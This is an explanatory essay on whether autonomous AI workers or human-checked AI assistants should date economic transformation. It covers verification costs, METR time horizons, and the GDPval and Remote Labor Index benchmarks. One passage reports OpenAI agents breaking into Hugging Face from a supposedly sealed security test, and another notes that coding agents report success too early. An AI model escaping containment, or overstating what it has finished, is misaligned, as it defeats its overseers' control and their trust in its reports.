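# Autonomous AI workers or checked AI assistants: which milestone dates economic transformation?

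## The two milestones and why the choice between them changes the forecast

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy usually tie the date to a milestone in what AI can do. Many forecasters choose the arrival of AI that can do a whole job without supervision. Critics think this gives the wrong date, because AI that makes mistakes may already raise output a great deal if people check its work. Others reply that checking holds output back, and that measured effects will stay small until people can stop doing it. The two milestones may be years apart, so the choice between them could move a forecast by years.

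### A council of ten

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) is a kind of in-house think tank for the White House, with a staff of about 35. Jason Furman, the economist who chaired it from 2013 to early 2017, told a reporter in October 2026 that if he had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). Many of his former colleagues disliked the remark. On November 1 he explained it and went further, writing that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him (Furman 2026, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*).

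People supervise every AI system in this smaller council. The ten people direct the systems, test the results by debating them with economists inside and outside the administration, attend meetings, and talk to the press and Congress. Furman says that this is not complete automation. Yet about 25 of the 35 posts disappear, and a forecaster waiting for AI that could do the chair's job would have recorded no change.

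This is Furman's judgement, and he has not tested it by comparing the advice of a council of ten with that of a council of thirty-five. He bases it partly on his time as a junior staffer under President Clinton, when he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen with their speeches. He thinks AI under their direction could do 95 percent of that work. He also draws on his experience with Paperwright, a system he built to write economics papers. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), an interview for the Technology Policy Institute, he described giving it one sentence about the British minimum wage, then teaching a class and having lunch. After three hours he had a 90-page paper. That is impressive, but a long paper is only indirect evidence about the quality of advice to a president.

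Some critics told Furman that the CEA's chair would be easier to replace than its staff. He answers that this depends on the mix of tasks in a job, not on talent or rank. A chair mostly briefs, testifies and persuades, while junior staff and some senior economists mostly analyse data and write at a computer. For the same reason, he thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring White House office that runs meetings and builds coalitions, are probably safer than senior staff at the CEA. Others object that AI invents facts, and he replies that they are thinking of weaker models or ones used badly.

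*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected several other objections from people who had done the work. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, called its work highly bespoke and said that a White House adviser must above all be able to read the room. Furman's plan keeps people for that role, so this objection mainly concerns how many must stay. Claudia Sahm, a former CEA and Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists would come from without junior posts, a worry Furman shares.

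Sahm's objection in *AI advising the White House?*, a column that Mint carried, is more fundamental. She disputes that a list of tasks describes what the council produces. She says its most important job is to stop bad ideas, which AI models tend not to call out, and that junior people who have not yet absorbed every tenet of economics are often the best at noticing when something does not add up. Furman distinguishes between reproducing what the council used to do and deciding what it should do now, and he grants that the second question is more important. His estimate of ten people applies only to reproducing past work.

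Casey Mulligan, who served at the council in President Trump's first term, built AI tools at two federal offices. He reported that the offices then needed more economists, because better and faster research raised demand for it. If that is typical, Furman could be wrong about the posts, and the critics of the autonomy milestone could still be right about output.

### What the terms mean

Checked AI is AI whose output a person reviews, and corrects or rejects, before anyone uses it. Autonomous AI labor is AI that does a whole job with no more supervision than a competent human worker gets. Human workers are supervised too (Stiglitz presumably read the young Furman's drafts before he delivered them), so AI can have its work reviewed and still count as autonomous. How close Furman's council comes to autonomous AI labor depends on how many hours the ten would spend on AI drafts, compared with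 the hours their predecessors spent on drafts by junior staff.

*What to do if you take AGI seriously*, an essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes systems that do white-collar tasks where people can correct mistakes cheaply from systems that carry out long projects with little oversight. It adds that people often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a further step, the replacement of most cognitive labor at acceptable cost and risk.

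Verification cost is the human time or money needed to establish that a piece of AI work is good enough to use. Suppose an economist takes eight hours to write a memo. If AI drafts it in minutes and the economist needs one hour to check it, the economist saves seven hours. If checking the draft means redoing the analysis, it saves no time.

People who know economics research well disagree about how much work it takes to check AI research. Furman told Irwin that the output is "completely reliable" when fact-checking agents, which are further AI systems, review it. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, gives reasons for doubt. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project in which AI writes papers on the effects of government policies. He and a colleague, Olaf Willner, ran an AI verifier over 1,000 of them. It found errors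 in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. The Economist and a verification firm called Refine also examined 100 papers that leading journals had accepted, and about one in ten had a grave error. The two exercises used different methods, so their error rates can't be compared directly. The Zurich results don't refute Furman, who was speaking of AI research "done properly", but they do show that a paper can look finished when most of the checking is still to be done.

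An AI agent can slice a dataset in hundreds of ways until some result looks statistically significant. A reader can guard against this by rerunning the analysis with altered data or methods. The same article reports a calculation by Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell that this takes 50 reruns when the author is human and 7,000 when it is an AI agent. Computers can do much of that rerunning. But Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that, for papers in economic theory, testing a suspected flaw takes less work with AI, while AI does not yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to locate the flaw. So AI may sharply reduce one part of the work of verification and leave another part nearly unchanged.

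Economic transformation means a change comparable to the industrial revolution, which forecasters often define as a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate. For a world economy that grows by about 3 percent a year, that would mean annual growth of something like 20 or 30 percent. Official documents now make the same comparison. The CEA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) introduces AI with it, and notes that industrializing nations pulled away from the rest after centuries in which most economies had grown at similarly slow rates.

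### Three dates inside one forecast

A forecast that gives a single year for transformation can conflate three dates. The first is when someone can demonstrate a system doing the work. The second is when firms use it, which means they have bought it, reorganized jobs around it and settled who is responsible for its mistakes. The third is when output changes enough to show up in economic statistics.

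The council shows how much capability, use and measured output can diverge. By Furman's account, the capability exists now, but use would begin only when a chair left the posts unfilled. National accountants value most government services at what they cost to provide, so a council of ten that did the work of thirty-five would at first appear as a fall in output.

Across the American economy, AI use is already spreading ahead of any large effect on productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup in productivity to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh similarly told a House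 committee that workers seemed "a bit more productive" and that he expected a material improvement over a long term that "can be quite far out", according to FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI 'hasn't displaced workers' so far, has boosted productivity*.

### Why people disagree about the milestone

Those who think an autonomy milestone comes too late argue that a firm gains as soon as AI and a checker together cost less than a worker alone on some task, even if AI can't do the whole job. The last few percent of a job, such as meetings, can delay full autonomy for years after the rest has become cheap. For these gains to change a whole economy, checking must take much less time than doing the work, and slower tasks must not keep the gains on particular tasks from raising final output.

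The opposing camp doubts that people can check AI's work quickly enough. AI can produce more drafts without adding qualified reviewers, so beyond some point reviewers' time limits how much work gets done. On a small scale, some economics journals already fear a flood of submissions, and the *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its fee to as much as $500 per paper in 2027 to keep out low-quality papers. This camp expects the large gains to arrive when AI can work without human checks, so it watches for something like a drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that a firm could take on like a new hire and leave to finish projects lasting weeks.

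Economic theory gives this camp some support. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), total output is higher when AI can work on its own as well as give advice than when it can only advise. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while advisory AI tends to help the least knowledgeable most. However, this result doesn't show whether an economy with advisory AI already produces much more than one with no AI. The model's advisory AI also differs from checked AI because it only helps a person do the work, whereas checked AI does the work itself and a person reviews it.

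A third possibility is that even autonomy would come years before transformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI, however the company declaring it defines the term, will not shock the economy, because new technology takes decades to spread. Industries would first need many complementary innovations, and diffusion happens "at human (and societal) timescales", according to the essay as reprinted in Machine Learning Times. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish an invention, such as a language model, from a product, such as a code editor built on it, and from the later stage in which people and firms adapt to the product. If he and Kapoor are right, the choice between the two AI milestones matters less than forecasters suppose, because neither would show when output will change.

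A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labor describes a "patient" group who expect brittleness, hallucinations and change management to slow adoption in firms. Brittleness and hallucinations are reasons to keep checking the models' work, and better models might remove them, but firms would still need change management even if the models were perfect.

AI's small effect on American productivity so far is consistent with all of these views, so it cannot settle the dispute. Firms that already use AI heavily are better evidence. If the need to check AI's work is what limits productivity, these firms should show modest gains and have overworked reviewers. If slow diffusion is what limits it, they should show large gains, but there should be few of them. If checked AI is enough to transform the economy, they should show large gains while people are still reviewing the work, and national output should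 rise as other firms follow.

### Level effects and growth effects

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what kind of rise in output counts. An economy that produces 100 units this year and grows by 2 percent a year will produce 181 after 30 years. If AI makes everyone 10 percent more productive, once, output after 30 years will be 199, still a tenth higher than it would have been and still growing at 2 percent. This one-off rise in output is called a level effect. AI would have a growth effect if it lifted the growth rate itself. At a lasting 4 percent, output would reach 324 after 30 years, and the gap would keep widening. With a tenfold rise in the growth rate, to 20 percent, output would pass 600 within ten years.

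A level effect and a growth effect are hard to tell apart while they are happening. A 10 percent gain that takes ten years to spread adds about one percentage point a year to growth for that decade and then stops. A level effect can also be large enough that almost anyone would call it transformative. If a whole economy went from thirty-five workers to ten for the same output over a decade, and the displaced workers found equally productive work, growth would run at about 13 percent a year for that decade. But Furman makes his claim about an office where most people write at computers, and it would be rash to extend it to nursing or construction.

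Some published estimates concern the level of output, and others concern its growth. In ProMarket's *What Economists Are Missing About AI* (2026), Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron predict about $2 trillion in long-run output gains, which is a level effect. If the figure is for the United States, whose economy is a little over $30 trillion, the gain is 6 or 7 percent. Ben Casselman's New York Times article *Economists Once Dismissed the A.I. Job Threat, but Not Anymore* (2026) describes a survey about growth. Most of the economists surveyed expected slightly faster growth, close to historical patterns, and a far more drastic change only if AI improved rapidly, which they thought unlikely but plausible.

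Tyler Cowen of George Mason University thinks the small estimates depend a good deal on their assumptions. According to *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, another Economist article in the Hindustan Times, he objects that a much-cited model by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, which implies modest productivity gains, assumes AI will not do new things. Doing old tasks more cheaply raises the level of output, but a steady supply of new products and ideas could raise its growth rate.

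Checked AI can produce a level effect if checking takes little work. A growth effect is harder to produce because the number of people who can check grows slowly. A council that needs ten people where it once needed thirty-five has seen a level effect. To keep output per person growing at 40 percent a year, it would have to do the same work with seven people the next year and five the year after, and each of them would have to check more work each year.

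## The drop-in remote worker and the autonomy it assumes

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known description of the drop-in remote worker in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay he published after leaving OpenAI. The AI worker would go through the same onboarding as a new hire, then message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software and submit code. Given a big project, it would do the equivalent of a person "going away for weeks to independently complete the project".

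Aschenbrenner expected something close to this by 2027. He writes that it would automate every job people can do remotely, but soon afterwards says only "a large number of jobs". He thought its arrival could bring a sudden jump in economic value, because firms could add such workers without first rebuilding their workflows. The agent works independently for those weeks, but he doesn't say whether a manager would then skim the finished project or spend days reviewing it. The firm would gain far less if the review took days.

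### The three missing abilities

Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4, then the leading model family, was already intelligent enough to do a good part of many people's jobs. He thought it lacked background knowledge of a particular workplace and the ability to reason at length, correct its own errors, and use a computer.

GPT-4 began each conversation like a clever recruit five minutes into the first day, who hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. Aschenbrenner suggested that firms could supply this background as text once models could take in enough of it at a time. That has largely happened, and a coding agent can now read the files on a user's computer. But a human recruit also gets better at the job over the following months, and agents remain weak at this. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* assesses OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and reports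 that the model loses what it learns during a run when the run ends. It adds that today's models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build the shared context that a colleague does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view from the way AI companies train their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that companies would not train models in particular skills, such as making PowerPoint slides, if they expected the models to learn them on the job. This is weaker evidence, since a company might teach slide-making simply because customers will pay for it this year. Daniel Miessler is more optimistic in *I Think AGI Just Happened*. He is 85 percent sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that people can install and treat like a knowledge worker, amounts to AGI by his preferred definition. He thinks the missing piece may have been integration, not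 a better model. Integration can give an agent access to a company's files and conversations, but it's less clear that it lets the agent remember its mistakes from last month.

Aschenbrenner expected computer use to be the most straightforward of the three. On OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, agents reached 60 percent in August 2025, according to a comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post. A typical skilled non-expert gets about 70 percent. That December, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #147*, an issue of his newsletter, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could operate a web browser. In 2026, Benjamin Todd still found in *Do we already have AGI?* that models often failed at simple web navigation.

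In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that OpenAI thought it had sealed off. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. After this, it is hard to argue that agents can't use a computer, although breaking into servers takes different skills from filling in an expenses form. The attack also gives employers a reason to supervise even competent agents.

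Aschenbrenner measured how long a model can reason in tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, or a few minutes of thought. A working week would take hundreds of thousands, and several months would take millions. He guessed that modest extra training might teach models to plan and to notice their own errors. This was a good forecast, and by Todd's account models now do coding tasks of several hours at an expert's level. But a token count measures only how long a model can keep working, and a firm that wants to leave it unsupervised needs to know how often its results are right.

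### Reach and reliability

METR measures autonomy with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50 percent success rate and about 3 hours for 80 percent. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable readings above 16 hours. It also called its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol not robust, so the May figures are still the better guide.

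Sixteen hours is two working days, short of the weeks Aschenbrenner wanted, and reliability lags further behind. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. Such a curve through the two May figures implies 95 percent success only on tasks of about half an hour, 99 percent only on tasks of about four minutes, and about a one-in-three chance of finishing a 40-hour project. These estimates extrapolate well past the two May figures, so none is very reliable on its own. Still, they illustrate how a model can do two days' work in one go and need someone to check all of it.

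The gap matters less when someone checks the AI's work. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, the AI gets it right half the time, and a reviewer needs two hours to determine whether it did. When the AI fails, the person does the task from scratch. On average, the firm uses ten hours of human time and saves six. If the review takes eight hours, the firm saves nothing. Without a reviewer, half the finished projects are wrong and nobody knows which ones. The same model can therefore be quite valuable when its work is checked but unusable as autonomous labor.

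Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) raised the problem of reliability two months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. It argued that a research agent that makes even occasional fabrications, and then builds on them, will soon produce nothing useful. Some of its other evidence is out of date. It cited a best score of 43 percent on the ARC reasoning puzzles, but in July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs them, verified a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the original set. The point about accumulating errors has held up better because it depends more on the length of a project than on the difficulty of any one step. It does not apply to an agent that catches its own errors, which is why Aschenbrenner paired long reasoning with error correction.

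METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, and many jobs have neither. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), recorded in July, Rob Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd. They include having AI managers run a real café and a real shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

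### What OpenAI and *AI 2027* ask for

The usual definitions of the drop-in remote worker and AGI differ in scope and in how much supervision they allow, though forecasters often treat the two as the same thing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this includes a lot of physical work, so it requires more than a remote worker. "Highly autonomous" rules out constant direction, but OpenAI does not limit the hours of supervision or the share of output that people may review. It also gives no date, saying only that the timeline "remains uncertain".

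The charter dates from 2018. In April 2026, Sam Altman published new principles that focus more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, because people set direction, make tradeoffs and apply judgment. That is compatible with high autonomy if people choose the projects and AI carries them out, but harder to reconcile with it if "judgment" includes reading every draft.

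In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the fictional company OpenBrain releases a remote worker called Agent-3-mini in July 2027. It costs a tenth as much as OpenBrain's best model and is still better than the company's typical employee. Replying to a critic, one of the scenario's authors said that in remote jobs outside AI research, Agent-3-mini would more likely match the median employee or do somewhat worse. The scenario thus covers remote work in general, though the model does some jobs better than others. *AI 2027* sets no explicit limit on supervision, but since it compares the model with an employee, the model can presumably have about as much supervision as an employee gets.

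Todd notes that the group behind the scenario has since moved to narrower milestones, such as an automated coder that could replace the entire software engineering staff of a leading AI project. That milestone is easier to recognize than AGI, but it dates a change in only one occupation.

### Did Claude Opus 4.5 already qualify?

At the end of 2025, some people who write about technology decided that AGI had arrived. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) traces this belief to updates that let Claude Code complete complex programming tasks far more reliably and with far less human supervision. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Executive Office of the President earlier that year, wrote that he "kinda basically" thought Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, met OpenAI's definition of AGI. He argued that anyone could now get custom software made with reasonable assurance of quality,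 and that software engineering is just getting computers to do things, which is much of what office workers do.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered by quoting the definition back to Ball, including the words "highly autonomous". *AI #147* reports that he also pointed out that most wages still go to humans and that labor productivity had not risen by more than 50 percent. Ball replied that models had been this good for "like a picosecond of human history", and that some definitions of advanced AI assume from the start that it will displace people. Greenblatt said he was offering wages only as evidence. Ball's point about timing answers the argument from what had happened so far, but Greenblatt had also said that he would not expect such a rise in productivity from Opus 4.5 even after many more firms adopted it. On that point, the two disagree about what the model could do.

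In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in January that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She doubts that a better prompt or better surrounding software would be enough, whereas Ball had said that the raw capability was there and only products and adoption were missing. Cotra points out that agents still lag people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thinks these gaps explain why agents do worse on long, open-ended projects even while they beat experts on one-shot tasks. Aschenbrenner had listed similar gaps eighteen months earlier. Cotra now avoids the term AGI and would rather ask whether AI systems could keep going if every human died.

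Ball's own account of his work helps to settle the matter, because it describes checked AI that is apparently very productive. In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* he lists what he did with coding agents in a month, including a model that predicts American corn yields, replications of three machine-learning papers and an automated search for state AI bills. The agents tend to report success too early, so he has them write a plan before starting and, for apps, a list of features with a way to verify each one. He still reads any bill he intends to write about.

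If OpenAI's definition left out "highly autonomous", Ball would have a respectable case, at least for work at a computer, where a person with these agents outperforms a person without them at many tasks. With those words included, his instructions for supervising the agents count against him. (Physical work would sink the claim on a literal reading anyway, but neither Greenblatt nor Cotra made much of that.)

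Others date AGI differently because they emphasize different words in its definition. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the key word is "general" and concludes that AGI is already here. Forrester announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra because Forrester's definition requires only competence in a specific domain under close supervision. Todd takes OpenAI's wording to mean that employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job, which he says has clearly not happened.

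These differences can make a forecast misleading without anyone noticing. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a panel whose members expected AGI within about five years. The moderator had defined AGI as AI that could do everything the best human experts can. Yet eight out of ten panelists also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said "we kind of already have AGI". Anyone who had taken their dates as forecasts of autonomous AI labor would have misread them.

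### What "unassisted" can mean

Autonomous AI labor may get as much supervision as a competent person does, but it's unclear whether to count that supervision per worker or per piece of work.

Suppose a manager spends two hours a week supervising each of ten staff, and the firm replaces them with ten agents that are just as reliable and five times as fast. If she still spends two hours on the amount of work one person did in a week, she needs 100 hours a week. If she spends two hours a week on each agent instead, each piece of work gets a fifth of the attention it used to get, and five times as many errors may get past her. So AI that is only as reliable as a person could count as a drop-in remote worker and still leave the manager as the bottleneck. To remove that bottleneck, AI would have to need less supervision for each piece of work than people do, which none of the definitions above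 requires.

People also need less supervision over time. A manager may check a new analyst's first memo line by line but skim the fiftieth, because the analyst remembers her corrections. An agent that doesn't retain corrections still needs the close review a new analyst gets. The manager can give it written instructions, but she then has to maintain them and notice when the agent doesn't follow them. On-the-job learning therefore affects both the quality of the agent's work and the amount of supervision it needs, which may never fall without such learning.

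Analysts can also lose their jobs for hiding a mistake, which is part of why a manager feels able to skim their work. Agents face nothing quite like that, so a firm may want to check an agent more closely than a person with the same error rate, particularly after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Whether full automation is the right target

In October 2026 Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI researchers put too much effort into full automation. Narayanan is one of the two writers who hold that AGI is not a milestone. Unger and Narayanan accept that automation is sometimes good, but they consider trying to automate all human labor deeply unpromising, both technically and economically. They want more work on AI that collaborates with people.

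They dislike delegation, in which a user assigns a task, walks away and comes back later to verify it. A human is formally in the loop, but only "standing at the starting line and then waiting at the finish line". This criticism applies to many checked AI assistants as well as to the drop-in remote worker. A reviewer who sees only the finished product has to work out how the agent got there, which can take nearly as long as doing the task.

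Unger and Narayanan propose agents that show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work, respond quickly enough for a conversation, and let a person steer them mid-task. They ask the reader to imagine coding agents that write programs directly in machine code, with no readable source code, so that programmers could run the programs but could hardly inspect or change them. In their view, fields such as law and medicine lack the public record of intermediate steps that made readable coding agents possible. If agents in those fields showed their steps, checking their work could take much less effort. Unger and Narayanan call their proposals tentative, and so far these are research directions without supporting results.

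The best reply to Unger and Narayanan is about growth. Todd points out that AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool. Electricity and computers were tools too, and growth continued at a steady 2 percent. AI that could do almost everything a person does would be more like an expansion of the workforce, and it could grow much faster than the human population. Collaboration doesn't offer that, because a person has to be present to steer the agent through each task. Unger and Narayanan may be right that collaboration produces better work, and even better business for now, but it is hard to see how it could make growth ten times faster.

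Companies may also pursue full automation even if critics advise against it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own activities once AI can handle them, because they could then work faster and more cheaply. But this reply depends on someone being able to build AI reliable enough to work unsupervised, which Unger and Narayanan doubt. If they are right, there will be no drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027, and whatever AI adds to output that year will come from people still working alongside it.

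## Two benchmarks of paid work, one with expert review and one without

In February 2026, the best AI model did at least as well as a professional on 74 percent of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of paid work. The best model managed 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, another benchmark of paid work, built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the two scores in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute. The scores seem to imply different things about how close AI is to working unsupervised, but much of the difference comes from the kind of work each benchmark contains.

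### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. People from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a finished product by a professional. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less.

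For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's and picked the better one or called a tie. The comparisons were meant to be blind, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. At the launch in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6 percent. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had 74 percent, made up of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties.

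OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor. This gain is on a different test, so it doesn't update the 74 percent.

### What review does to a 90-fold speedup

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues call this the naive ratio, because it ignores quality. They also estimated the time an expert would need to try the AI once, review the result, and do the task from scratch if the result wasn't good enough:

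expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the AI takes, R is the expert's review time, w is the share of AI products that beat the human one, and H is the time the expert needs without AI.

The average task in the subset takes an expert 404 minutes. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes, and the expert then takes 109 minutes to review the result. A good result saves the expert almost five hours, but after a bad one the expert still has to do the whole task. GPT-5 won 39 percent of the time, so the expert has to redo 61 percent of the tasks, which adds 246 minutes on average. The total is about 360 minutes per task, which saves the expert 44 minutes. This is a speedup of 1.12, compared with 90 when review and redone work are left out.

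An expert who keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough does somewhat better. The cost estimates follow the same pattern. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper before review, 1.18 times cheaper after one try and 1.63 times cheaper after repeated tries. Patwardhan and colleagues give these speed figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Share of wins | Speedup before review | With review and rework, one try | With review, repeated tries |
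|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The raw speedup falls as the models get better. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four but would have slowed the expert down, because the expert would have had to review its drafts and then discard most of them. With these review times, trying the AI saves time only if it wins more than about 28 percent of the time.

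The formula also limits the possible speedup. The checking ratio, meaning the hours of human checking needed per hour of human-equivalent work, is 109 divided by 404, or 0.27. At that ratio, even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast. If GPT-5.2 Pro needed the same running and review times as GPT-5, its 60 percent win rate would give a speedup of about 1.5, or 1.8 if the expert also accepted ties. A model that matches professionals would therefore less than double the expert's speed as long as the expert reviews everything this carefully.

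These estimates are rough, and some of their assumptions are too unfavorable to the AI. The formula assumes that the expert completely redoes every product that fails to beat the professional's. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, the speedup would be a little over two. Experts can also repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and the comparison leaves out the time they spend reviewing human work.

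Other assumptions also favor the AI. The calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, but models failed more often on the longer tasks, which take the most time to redo. This alone could eliminate a saving of 44 minutes. The reviewers could also compare the AI's work with a professional's version, but a firm that already had that version wouldn't need the AI. Finally, the formula assumes that the review catches every failure, although GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the estimate leaves out the harm from any that the review misses.

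### Whole projects that a client must accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects, built mostly from past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project includes a brief, input files and a professional's finished product. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and cost $633 on average. They include animating the features of a set of earbuds, arranging a song for particular instruments and drawing up floor plans.

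The AI receives the brief and the files and hands in its work once. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of autonomy than GDPval is. GDPval also grades work that nobody has corrected, but its tasks are mostly pieces of a larger job, and its estimate of savings depends on an expert who can redo the failures. The Remote Labor Index counts a nearly right project as a failure. A client who looks over a finished delivery supervises the AI about as much as they would a freelancer, so an AI that passed reliably would count as autonomous labor for the length of a project.

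An AI that scored 100 percent on the benchmark still wouldn't be a drop-in remote worker. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They accept that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at these kinds of work.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1 percent covered only 218 projects, because the American government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. At worst, if Fable 5 had failed all the untested projects, its score would have been 14.6 percent, according to The Decoder's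 *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the November 10 ranking with 41.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent. The top score has doubled about every three months, but it can't double twice more because the maximum is 100 percent.

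Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent that criticizes each delivery as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the second approves it or the money runs out. This still counts as autonomous work because no person takes part.

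AI judges can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3 percent. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why judging is difficult. The client had asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, and AI agents are still weak at that.

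### Where the gap comes from

Human checking explains little of the gap between 74 and 4 percent, because both benchmarks grade the work as the AI delivers it. Checking matters much more to how useful an AI with a given score is to a firm. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project that had taken a person 29 hours. GDPval's reviewers took 109 minutes to judge work that had taken a person less than seven hours.

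Putting the Remote Labor Index's figures into GDPval's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a client tries Fable 5.2 first and hires a freelancer when it fails. At a success rate of 41.3 percent and with 11 minutes of review, the average project takes about 17 hours of human time instead of 29, a speedup of 1.7. GPT-5 had nearly the same success rate on GDPval and gave a speedup of 1.12. If reviewing the freelance projects took as large a share of the work as it does on GDPval, the speedup would fall to about 1.2. (These figures leave out the time the AI spends working, which can be many hours but costs nobody's attention.)

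Checking may come to take longer than eleven minutes. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that evaluators may need more time as the AI's work becomes more complex. Many early failures were obvious, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The bathroom picture was a less obvious failure, and it would have fooled anyone who looked only at the pictures. The checking ratio could therefore rise as models improve, which would offset part of the gain from their higher success rates.

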